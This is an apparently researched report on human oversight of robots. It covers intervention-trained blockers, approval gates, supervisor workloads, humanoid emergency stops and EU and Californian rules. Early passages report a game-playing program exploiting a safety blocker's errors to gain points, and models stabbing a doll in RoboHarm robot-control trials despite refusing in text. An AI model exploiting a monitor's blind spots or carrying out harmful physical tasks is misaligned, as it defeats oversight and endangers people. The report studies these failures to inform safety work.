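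The researchers invented a "catastrophe" for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own shields. These catastrophes were easy to recognise, and the scheme prevented them without slowing the program's learning. A program that was only penalised for each catastrophe kept causing them, because it lost what it had learned about avoiding them once they became rare.

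The scheme failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The blocker reduced these deaths but did not prevent them all. The program could score more points by dying and repeating the level, and its search for points led it to situations that the blocker misjudged. A robot rewarded for finishing quickly could find a blocker's errors in the same way, without any intention to evade it.

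The amount of human work is also a problem. Saunders and colleagues estimated it from the time a person takes per decision, t, the number of dangerous examples the blocker needs, n, and the fraction of situations that are dangerous, f:

human time = t × n / f

If one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, the blocker needs 1,000 dangerous examples, and each decision takes one second, a person would have to watch for about 2,800 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work, spent almost entirely on safe movements. Collecting the vetoes takes longer with a safer robot, because it makes dangerous movements less often.

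Researchers have since used human interventions to train real robots. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023), Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues had people watch robot arms at work and take over when necessary. The robots learned from the record of both their own actions and the people's, with extra weight on the moments when a person had intervened. On real hardware, the success rate was 27% higher than with earlier methods. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), Liu, Dass and colleagues came closer to a blocker, with software that learned from past interventions to predict failures and call a person before they happened.

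Both projects moved the idea from games to robots, and the second kept a person available after training, unlike Saunders and colleagues' scheme. But both measured whether the robot finished its task. People take over far more often because a robot has missed its grasp than because it is about to hurt somebody, so a monitor trained on records of these takeovers will mostly learn to recognise missed grasps.

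### Refusing, doubting and calling a person

Robots that run on general-purpose AI models could make all of these judgements with the same model that plans the task. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026, includes a vision-language-action (VLA) model and another model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the work and talks to people.

The company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with the release, a safety benchmark that measures whether the planning model can refuse unsafe uses of the VLA, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human intervention when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These abilities go beyond those of KnowNo, which cannot reject every sensible option as too dangerous.

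DeepMind's two announcements describe these abilities but give no scores for them, and the model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to a separate safety technical report for the results. A buyer would want to know both how often such a model fails to ask a person when it should and how often it asks needlessly, because a model that asks about everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

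Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear, which works as a protective stop. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the same feature in earlier models, cautions that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A company would still need a certified scanner if people's safety depended on the stop.

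The model's timing also matters for a pour. Hansen and Xu tested whether it could find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A kettle that pours 50 ml per second would release another 48 ml in that time. A mug may have room for that, but it is too much to pour on a hand.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that in DeepMind's previous benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, models understood physical danger better from text than from video. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and the smaller models that can run on board a robot scored lower than large ones in data centres. A robot that loses its connection may therefore be worse at judging when to ask a person, as well as unable to reach one. *ARC* also argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests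 a model's behaviour without establishing what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A robot may be allowed to carry a kettle in a staff kitchen but not in a nursery, even if it runs the same model in both. The July evaluation predates DeepMind's newest model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as safer and more reliable.

Independent tests give reasons not to rely on a model's refusals. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven language models on the RoboHarm tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and concluded that refusals in text do not carry over to robot control. In the original RoboHarm trials, 20 of the 22 explicit refusals came from one model refusing one task, according to Popular AI. *Inspect Robots* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and three other models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, although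 Astra had usually stabbed a doll in the original RoboHarm trials. Because results can vary this much between tests, a buyer cannot assume that a published refusal rate will hold in their own building.

### A gate with nobody behind it

A robot does not have to recognise a hazard if its software requires approval for every action of a certain kind. Qin and colleagues tested this approach in April 2026, in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. Each of the robot's abilities, such as grasping or moving to a location, had a risk label. In spaces shared with people, medium- and high-risk actions needed approval.

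With the gate in place, the system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, whereas all of them went ahead without it. The blocking follows from the design, because commands could reach the simulated robot only through the gate, and it confirms that the software followed its rule.

The approvals came from a random number generator, which was as likely to approve a dangerous request as a safe one, so the experiment did not test human judgement. How often a person would give the right answer is still unknown. Qin and colleagues state this limitation and leave a study with real people for later. Approval would be useless if the robot could act before getting an answer, and the experiment shows that a gate can hold it back until then.

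Whether the robot asks also depends on the risk labels. If pouring is labelled low risk, the robot will never ask before pouring onto a hand, and if it is labelled high risk, the robot will ask before filling every mug. Because the label applies to pouring in general, it cannot be used to tell these cases apart, so the person has to do so each time.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers introduced problems after approval, while the robot was already moving. Their monitoring software detected 61% of these problems, but only 25% of the cases in which a person came close, mainly because it was set to look for people only in spaces designated as shared. A movement that a supervisor had correctly judged to be safe would endanger someone who walked into a supposedly empty room after the approval.

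### Ten robots and one supervisor

Every question takes up someone's time. Suppose ten robots each send the same supervisor six requests an hour, and each request takes an average of 45 seconds to answer. The supervisor then spends 45 minutes of every hour answering 60 requests, or 75% of the time, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.

The robots would still wait a long time, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. If both arrivals and handling times vary randomly, in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait before the supervisor turns to a request is:

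wait = s × b / (1 − b)

Here s is the average handling time and b is the fraction of time the supervisor is busy. If s is 45 seconds and b is 0.75, the average wait is 135 seconds. The answer then takes another 45 seconds, so a robot stands still for three minutes on average. About one request in seven waits more than five minutes before the supervisor looks at it.

The wait rises steeply as the supervisor's spare time runs out.

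| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 27 s |
| 8 | 60% | 68 s |
| 10 | 75% | 135 s |
| 12 | 90% | 405 s |
| 13 | 97.5% | about 29 minutes |
| 14 | More than 100% | Grows without limit |

The model assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are waiting, but a robot that has stopped to wait makes no new requests. If each robot asks six times per hour of working time, rather than per hour on the clock, the average wait for ten robots falls to about 51 seconds, partly because the robots get less done. The 135-second figure is a better guide if robots can carry on with other work and make new requests while they wait for an answer.

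If two supervisors shared one queue of requests from the ten robots, the wait would fall from 135 seconds to about 7. With twenty robots and two supervisors, which keeps the original ratio, sharing a queue would still cut the wait to about 58 seconds, because one supervisor can take the next request while the other deals with a slow one. The ratio of robots to people is therefore not very informative by itself, as with robotaxis.

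Asking fewer questions would also shorten the wait. If a better method of deciding when to ask reduced requests by 24%, the top of the range that Ren and colleagues reported, the wait for ten robots would fall from 135 to about 60 seconds. But developers can also cut requests by raising the threshold for keeping an option, so that fewer options remain. This also shortens the queue, but the robot makes more mistakes without asking.

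### What the robot does while it waits

A robot that may wait several minutes for an answer has to wait in a safe state. Qin and colleagues note that robots often cannot pause safely in the middle of a task. If a robot arm asks after it has started tilting a kettle, the person has no time to answer. The arm should ask before it picks the kettle up or, if it is already holding the kettle, put it down upright and out of reach before asking.

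The robot therefore has to check for hazards before it moves. The mug and the hand are visible before the arm lifts anything, so the robot can ask then. If the hand appears only during the pour, the answer would come too late. Even a supervisor with an empty queue needs 45 seconds to respond, and a kettle pouring 50 ml per second would release more than 2 litres in that time. The robot has to stop pouring by itself, and can ask afterwards whether to continue.

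If the person doesn't answer, the robot should treat that as a refusal. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions by default if the approval software crashes, which they call failing closed. They acknowledge that halting can cause harm in time-sensitive tasks, so a robot holding a heavy load needs a way to lower it without approval.

An approval can also go out of date. The supervisor judges a picture taken when the robot asked, or at best the scene at the moment they answered. The robot should look again just before it moves, and ask again if a person has come closer or the mug has moved. Each approval should also expire after a few seconds. Repeated requests lengthen the queue, which makes the pictures older and the approvals more likely to expire. A busy system could then spend much of its time asking again. Giving repeated requests priority would help, because the supervisor already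 knows the scene.

### How approval becomes routine

Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous. At 60 requests an hour, the supervisor would see a dangerous one about every three hours and twenty minutes. Mackworth found that attention began to decline after half an hour. A supervisor who approved every request without looking at the pictures would still be correct 99.5% of the time.

Supervisors also have an incentive to rush. If the supervisor spends 15 seconds on each request instead of 45, they are busy only 25% of the time and the average wait falls from 135 seconds to 5. The robots work more, customers complain less, and the supervisor looks efficient to their manager. Rushing also leads the supervisor to approve more dangerous movements, but this may go unnoticed for months because most dangerous movements end in a near miss that nobody records.

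A company could measure this by adding test requests with a known danger, such as a recorded scene with a hand under the spout, and counting how many the supervisor refuses. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The tests would also give supervisors feedback on their performance, and such feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Three test requests an hour would raise the average wait for ten robots from 135 to about 167 seconds, so the company would have to accept slower robots or employ more people.

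The form of the question may also matter. A supervisor can answer "Approve pour?" without looking at the picture. KnowNo's question requires more attention because the person has to choose between the mug on the counter and the mug in somebody's hand, and neither is always right. A robot could also give its reason for asking, such as a hand within 10 cm of the mug. This directs the supervisor's attention to the danger the robot has detected, but may draw it away from one the robot has missed.

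## The humanoid: when stopping is itself dangerous

An emergency stop works on a factory arm because the arm's base is fixed to the floor and its brakes hold the joints when the power is cut. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone presses a button that cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

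Locking the joints is not a reliable solution either. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, advises engineers to assume that a locked pose is unstable. The robot may have one foot in the air or be leaning too far forward.

According to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2021), ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop that creates no additional hazards, but exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. A button that makes a humanoid fall beside a worker hardly meets the requirement, but without one, people would have no quick way to stop a robot that is swinging its arms at them.

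### The energy and duration of a fall

Digit 5, a humanoid that the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to Фокин (2026), in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*. We can estimate the energy of its fall by treating it as a rigid, uniform rod that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass is then at half its height, and the fall releases:

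E = mgh/2 = 129 × 9.81 × 1.81/2 ≈ 1,150 J

Here m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the robot's height. Digit 5 would have to run at about 4.2 m/s to have the same energy.

The duration depends on how far the robot is already leaning. The table assumes the robot is leaning by 5° and not yet moving when the power goes off. It compares Digit 5 with a humanoid of average size, using Prather and Keller's figures.

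| | Digit 5 | Average humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 129 kg | 66 kg |
| Height | 1.81 m | 1.63 m |
| Energy released | 1,150 J | 530 J |
| Duration of the fall | 1.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Speed of the head at the floor | 7.3 m/s | 6.9 m/s |

A real robot would probably fold at the knees and hips, so it would fall faster and closer to its own feet, and friction in the joints would absorb some of the energy. An object in free fall takes about 0.4 seconds to drop 0.9 m, so a collapse should take between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds. A walking robot would already have some forward speed.

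Someone who takes one second to react to the slowest of these falls has 0.3 seconds left to move, enough to walk about half a metre. They might step aside in time, but they could not back away far enough, because the head can land 1.8 m from the feet and outstretched arms reach further. Gravity drives the fall, so capping the speed of the motors would not help. The head would hit the floor almost 30 times as fast as a factory arm is allowed to move in manual mode.

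Cutting the power is therefore much less dangerous when nobody is within about 2.5 m, or when the robot is already lying on the floor.

### What must keep working after the stop command

Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting power to a walking humanoid removes its ability to catch itself or descend under control. FORT sells robot safety systems, so it benefits if customers want more elaborate stops, but he is right about the physics. However, every alternative to cutting power relies on part of the robot still working, and that part may have the fault that led someone to press the stop button.

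The robot can kneel or crouch. If this lowers Digit 5's centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m, a fall from the new position releases about 630 J instead of 1,150 J. The leg motors, their power supply, the balance sensors and the control software all have to work until the knees reach the floor, and the floor there has to be clear. A factory arm has a timer that cuts the power if braking takes too long, but if a timer cut a humanoid's power halfway through the crouch, the robot would fall.

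The robot can also freeze its arms while its legs keep balancing. This works well when someone is already very close, because the robot barely moves. It needs the same equipment as kneeling, but that equipment must keep working for as long as the robot stands. Digit 5's battery lasts 90 minutes, so the robot eventually has to sit down or get help.

A walking robot cannot freeze immediately. It has to take a final step, and a simple model of balance gives the distance by which its foot must land ahead of its centre of mass:

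x = v√(z/g)

Here v is the walking speed and z is the height of the centre of mass. For v = 1 m/s and z = 0.9 m, x is about 0.3 m. The robot also keeps moving while it swings its leg forward, so its stopping distance has to include that movement as well as x.

To step away from a person, a humanoid has to keep its balance, detect everyone nearby, find clear floor and choose a direction. Prather and Keller warn that movements on the way to a safe state can add hazards even when they prevent a fall. The Cruise car in San Francisco had already stopped, but its software had lost track of the pedestrian underneath, so it pulled over with her still there. A humanoid could make a similar mistake by backing away from one worker into another.

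A robot carrying something may need to put it down before it stops. Digit 5 can lift 23 kg. Holding that weight 40 cm in front of the robot's centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 cm, so letting go suddenly would disturb its balance as well as endanger people's feet. To lower the load, the robot needs working arms and grippers, balance, somewhere to put the load, and several seconds. Taking that time is reasonable when a supervisor has withdrawn permission but nobody is in danger, though it is far too slow when the robot is about to crush someone's hand.

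None of these exits works if the robot loses all power. Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0 the power goes off, and at level 1 brakes slow the movement. At level 2 the robot curls up regardless of its surroundings. At level 3 it uses its sensors to plan a safer exit, and one version keeps enough reserve power to finish. A level 4 robot always moves so that a collapse would miss people. Only level 4 protects people without relying on anything working after the power fails, but the robot must know beforehand where everyone is, and in a crowd there may be no safe direction to fall.

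A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this problem, but it is unsuited to stairs and rough ground. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger safety risk near people. Removing a hazard is normally the first step in machine safety, so a company with level floors should have a good reason for choosing legs.

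A controlled stop can also confuse the person who triggers it. If the robot keeps moving after they press the button, they may think the button has failed and try to grab the robot. A distinctive light or sound could confirm that the robot has received the command. Digit 5 already uses such signals to warn people that it is about to move.

### How Digit came to kneel

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company arrived at the current safety design of its humanoid, Digit. Up to the third generation, a remote emergency stop was the only dedicated safety function. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if it lost communication with that controller. Later versions had an onboard safety computer separate from the main control system, and could come to a controlled stop before the power went off or when the connection was lost.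 Staff at customers' sites also received a control pendant. Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so it kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

Digit 5 is supposed to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Cameras and other sensors send data to an onboard computer, which runs software that detects people. The robot's safety system then triggers a protective stop, making the robot avoid the person, stop or sit down. NVIDIA supplies the computer and its safety software, while Agility developed the detection system itself.

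Whether kneeling protects someone at a corner depends on how soon the robot detects them. Suppose detection takes 0.3 seconds and kneeling takes another second. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.1 m in that time, so the robot has to detect them from about 3.9 m away to be down before they come within 1.8 m. Someone who first appears 2 m away would be within range of a fall before the robot finished kneeling, and it might be safer for the robot to stand still. These times are assumptions, because Agility's account gives no detection range or kneeling time.

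*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has also brought in FORT to add protection from outside the robot. The additions include a hand-held pendant that lets a person stop the robot, and systems that detect what the robot's own sensors cannot. A camera mounted above the corner, for example, could detect someone before they came into the robot's view. The pendant is slower, since a supervisor who needed one second to notice the person, instead of 0.3 seconds, would have to start reacting when the person was about 5 m away. It is more useful for problems that the detector was not built to recognise, such as a robot about to put a bin down on a cable.

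### What outsiders have confirmed about Digit

An Agility representative told McKinsey, in *Meet your robotic coworker*, that working safely near people is "a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." Melonee Wise, who was Agility's product chief, had earlier told Tech Briefs that there were "zero" humanoids that could do this.

No independent body had confirmed Digit's safety when Agility announced its work with NVIDIA in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Digit would first go through laboratory checks against several standards, including IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for AI in safety functions, with final third-party certification to come later. Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era* cautions that NVIDIA is offering an architecture and test tools, not a guarantee of safety. Claims Journal's report on the September launch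 mentions no certificate. At launch, the public evidence that Digit 5 is safe without a fence consisted mainly of the company's statements and its video. Agility plans to give its first customers access in the first half of 2027, which leaves some time for certification.

Prather and Keller argue that balance also doesn't fit well into certification based on the usual performance levels, which concern equipment faults, because a robot can fall over without anything being broken, for example if someone pushes it on a slippery floor. They consider the rate of success in defined situations a better measure, and propose tests in which people deliberately destabilise a robot and record how often it recovers, how hard it hits the ground and what position it ends up in. No published standard contains such tests for humanoids.

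Person detection raises a similar problem, since the software may fail to recognise someone behind a stack of boxes even when every component is working. Suppose a robot encounters 20 people an hour and misses one in 10,000. It would miss someone every 500 hours on average. A warehouse with 150 such robots, the number Agility's business chief used as an example when arguing against barriers, would have a miss about every three hours and twenty minutes. Most misses would not injure anyone, but at that scale even a very good detector needs another safeguard. Agility itself calls for measuring the detection failures of AI models and monitoring their performance after deployment, and those figures would be much more useful to a buyer than the video.

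### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 will be the first international safety standard written for industrial robots that must actively balance. By mid-2026, ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft, an early version that experts comment on before national standards bodies vote. DIN, the German standards body, started a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard as a German and European one. In October 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) still described the rules for humanoids without fences as nowhere near ready. Digit 5 could therefore reach its first customers before the standard is finished.

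According to ISO's public summary, the new standard covers all significant hazards of robots that could become unstable without power, so it should include falls caused by a stop. But the summary doesn't specify what a stop function must do, including whether a humanoid must kneel, how quickly, or with how much reserve power. Prather and Keller point to a phrase common in existing standards, that a stop must introduce no new hazards. If the new standard kept that wording, almost any movement a humanoid makes to avoid falling could break the rule. A more workable requirement would compare the risk of stopping with the risk of letting the robot continue.

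The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover homes or robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by a person. It would not have covered the dancing humanoid in the San Jose restaurant, because that robot was among customers. A second part, on how companies integrate these robots into their sites, is still to come.

Agility is contributing to the standard and leading some of the related work. Its involvement is valuable because few organisations have as much experience of humanoids falling over in factories. But it also has an interest in requirements that its own design can meet, so customers and safety inspectors have a reason to take part in the consultation too.

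### Injuries and interventions so far

Public accounts of humanoids hurting people give engineers little to learn from. Agility mentions demonstrations in which other companies' robots bumped into or struck people, but doesn't identify any of them. Wise cited a video of a humanoid "having a meltdown" as an example of what faulty motors or sensors can do. Neither account covers what a supervisor saw, how quickly anyone reacted, or whether a stop worked.

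The San Jose incident is better documented, and it shows another danger of stopping a humanoid by hand. If the app on the worker's phone had cut the power, the three people restraining the robot would suddenly have had to support its weight. A humanoid can fall on anyone close enough to restrain it, so staff need a stop they can use from a few metres away.

Operating hours do not settle the question either. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. Even if nobody was injured in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury per 22,000 hours (about 11 years of full-time work for one robot), at the 95% confidence level. Earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so their record is only weak evidence of how often an unfenced robot would hurt someone.

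### Heavy loads, drones and approved exits

Other robots also depend on power to remain safe. A suction gripper that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a 20 kg part that falls 2 m hits the floor after 0.64 seconds with about 390 J of energy. A gripper held closed by springs would keep hold of the part, but it would also keep hold of a hand it had closed on, so the safe response depends on what is in the gripper.

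A drone that loses power 10 m up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s. A drone that still has power can hover, but only while its rotors, position sensors and battery keep working. To land, it also needs clear ground below. ISO 25785-1 does not cover flying robots.

Gill-Lakhowal proposes that each action have an approved exit, which would require engineers to settle these questions in advance. Gill-Lakhowal also notes that some exits may already exist in PackML, a set of standard operating states for packaging machines, or in ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes. Engineers still need to check that these exits cover every action and record who approved each one. For a humanoid that moves bins, a simple version might look like this.

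| Moment in the task | Supervisor withdraws permission, nobody in danger | Person suddenly comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with empty hands | Kneel, then switch off | Kneel if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| Walking with a bin | Finish the step, lower the bin, then kneel | Take one last step and stand still with the bin |
| Placing a bin on a conveyor | Finish placing it, then kneel | Stop the arms and keep balancing |
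| Lying on the floor | Switch off | Switch off |

The right-hand column shows that one exit per task is not enough, because the same movement may need a different ending depending on where people are. The robot has to choose the ending using its sensors or a person's instruction. A supervisor would not have time to choose from a menu. A single button that starts the exit is easier to use, provided the robot falls back on a simple default when its sensors are unreliable. Standing still is a reasonable default if the robot can still balance. If its balance is also failing, crouching at least reduces the height of the fall.

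Gill-Lakhowal's suggested test, withdrawing permission at random points, could miss the most dangerous moments because they are often brief. Suppose a task lasts 20 seconds and the robot is hard to stop safely for only 0.2 seconds, while it has one foot in the air and a bin in its hands. A hundred random withdrawals would hit that moment once on average, but would have a 37% chance of missing it completely. Engineers should therefore also time some withdrawals for when the robot is on one foot, at full reach and carrying its heaviest load, with a crash-test dummy standing where a person would be.

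## European and Californian rules on supervising autonomous machines

Technical standards such as ISO 10218 specify how a robot should stop, and laws can specify who must be able to stop it. California requires an operator at the controls of a moving farm machine. The European Union lets a supervisor watch some autonomous machines from a distance, as long as they can see where the machine is working. The EU's AI Act lists what a human overseer must be able to do.

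### What a remote supervisor may do in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode that provides all the essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". A self-driving warehouse truck would normally qualify, but cars and farm tractors generally fall outside the regulation because separate EU laws cover them.

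Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a "supervisory function", which sends information and alerts to a supervisor and accepts a few commands. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but may not direct its ordinary work. Someone who guides a machine by remote control counts as its driver, and stricter rules apply. For example, the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected confirmation signal does not arrive in time.

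The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. However, the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch all the time. The machine must alert them to any danger that requires them to intervene, but these provisions do not require it to check that anyone is looking at the screen.

### A yard robot and a blind corner

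The function may accept the supervisor's orders only when the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area "directly or indirectly". The regulation does not define "indirectly". A robot might, for instance, carry pallets across a yard where the corner of a building hides a few metres of its route from the supervisor's window. The last column of the table below is an interpretation of the wording.

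| What the supervisor has | What it shows at the corner | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror, or a live camera on the wall | The hidden stretch, before the robot arrives | Probably |
| A camera on the robot | The hidden stretch, but only once the robot has turned | Doubtful |
| A map with the robot's position | The robot, but not a person its sensors have missed | Probably not |

The safest reading of the rule is that it calls for the wall camera, because the supervisor must also have a "complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation and movement in its working area. Even with that camera, the picture may be narrow or delayed, as it is for surgeons and others who operate remotely.

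Read literally, the condition also applies to stop commands. If the wall camera failed, the function would have to reject a stop command even from a supervisor who had just heard a scream from the yard. A manufacturer could avoid this by making the robot stop automatically when the picture is lost.

Seeing the corner helps the supervisor more with restarting the robot than with stopping it. Suppose someone steps out 1.5 m in front of the robot while it is moving at 1.5 m/s. With the reaction times and braking used earlier, the robot would travel 2.4 m before stopping if a supervisor who was already watching stopped it, and about 1.0 m if a sensor did. After an unexplained stop, the supervisor has time to check whether anyone is lying in front of the robot, and is not allowed to restart it without a view of the area.

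This condition covers only the supervisor's orders. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco moved off by itself, so a similar restriction on its remote staff would not have stopped it.

The Machinery Regulation therefore relies mainly on automatic limits. An autonomous machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows this is necessary. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. If the supervisor sends the yard robot to a safe position and someone is in the way, the robot must protect that person.

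### Which robots does Article 14 of the AI Act cover?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the abilities the Act expects of an overseer, which include monitoring for anomalies, staying alert to over-reliance on the system, interpreting its outputs, and intervening or overriding it. The overseer must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A stop button that made a humanoid robot collapse onto someone would probably not meet this requirement.

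As of December 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet apply to any robot, and it will apply directly to fewer robots than lawmakers first planned. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 has no direct effect. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on occupational safety standards, describes the move as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

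| Robot with high-risk AI | Source of the oversight duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm, warehouse robot or humanoid | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Article 14, alongside the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot used for a purpose on the Act's own high-risk list, such as remote biometric identification | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |

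Self-driving cars and farm tractors were already outside Article 14's direct reach, so any equivalent duty would have to come from vehicle law.

The first two rows apply only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or its failure endangers people or property. Software that triggers a protective stop when it detects a person clearly qualifies. Software that only shortens a robot's route may not, because the European Union does not count functions intended solely to optimise performance as safety functions. A vision-language-action model that moves a heavy arm is harder to classify because its purpose is to do the job, but its failure could injure someone.

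A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14's oversight duty until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### California's operator at the controls

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* contains a much simpler rule. Any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may ride elsewhere on the machine if the necessary controls are there too. On a tractor that drives itself, the operator is in practice a supervisor.

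The main exception is for machines that follow a furrow. Their operator may walk nearby if the machine travels at no more than 2 mph (0.9 m/s), the operator has a good view of its course and of any workers close by, and the controls are within 10 feet (3 m). Even at these limits, the machine would travel about 2.6 m before it began to slow if the operator took one second to react and then walked 3 m to the brake.

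Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, traces the rule to about 1960. Praveen Penmetsa, the chief executive of Monarch Tractor, argued that the rule suited furrow-guided tractors that could neither detect people nor stop themselves (Vegetable Growers News, *Industry decries Cal/OSHA decision against autonomous tractor maker*, 2022). Such machines were dangerous without an operator. *Driverless Tractors*, a law review article, reports five accidents involving non-compliant driverless tractors between September 1996 and October 1997, in which three people died and two suffered severe limb injuries.

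### The petitions to allow driverless tractors

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned unsuccessfully for a change to the rule in 2018. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes California's workplace safety rules, the association argued that new machines would need to work close to people and that the rule would severely limit their use. In its evaluation, Cal/OSHA noted that federal rules contain no equivalent requirement.

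Monarch, which makes tractors that can run with or without a driver, tried again in December 2021. It already had temporary permission to test them in California, and it asked the Standards Board to turn the conditions of that permission into a general exception. The board rejected the petition by four votes to three in June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

The board recognised that the tractors might improve safety, but several members objected that Monarch's trial had not involved farmworker unions or labour advocacy groups, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. Members later complained that the trial had produced too little data, although Cal/OSHA had itself decided what data Monarch should collect.

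Worker groups have argued for a person on board because sensors can fail. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* quotes Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers as saying that without a human safety operator on the tractor, the risk to workers in front of or behind it would be "very significant". A representative of the Operating Engineers union has called for more information on accidents and near misses.

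Farm groups and manufacturers reply that the rule endangers the operator. A rider can be crushed if the tractor rolls over, or exposed to the pesticide it sprays. The California Farm Bureau also calls the situation "absurd" because similar machines already run without a rider in parks and on roadsides. Growers add that the rule hinders the trials that could produce the missing data.

There is too little evidence to settle the dispute. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that a state advisory committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, because accident reports rarely distinguish them from ordinary ones. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore not evidence that the tractors are safe.

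### The position in California in late 2026

Cal/OSHA softened its position in August 2024. It said in a memo that farmers may use driverless tractors if no workers are in the danger zone, which largely limits them to empty fields. In late 2025, after the advisory committee had met three times, the board's staff set out four options:

- allow only light, low-powered and slow autonomous machines in fields with people
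- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- require Cal/OSHA's approval before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule, and keep granting individual exemptions

Several industry representatives preferred the last option because they feared the others would be slow and overwhelm Cal/OSHA with applications. The board's chair said the board would not decide soon.

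The operator rule was still in force in August 2026, when *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) described its effect on vineyard machines that fight disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026. The notice gives the code sections under consideration as "TBD", so the board had not yet decided which rules it might change.

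### How the three rules treat automatic limits

| Rule | What it requires of the person | How it treats automatic limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's tractor rule | To be at the controls | Gives no credit for sensors that detect people |
| EU Machinery Regulation | To see the machine's movement and working area when giving orders | Makes them the main protection, which the supervisor's orders do not suspend |
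| Article 14 of the AI Act | To be able to understand, override and interrupt the system | Treats an AI-based limit as something a person must oversee |

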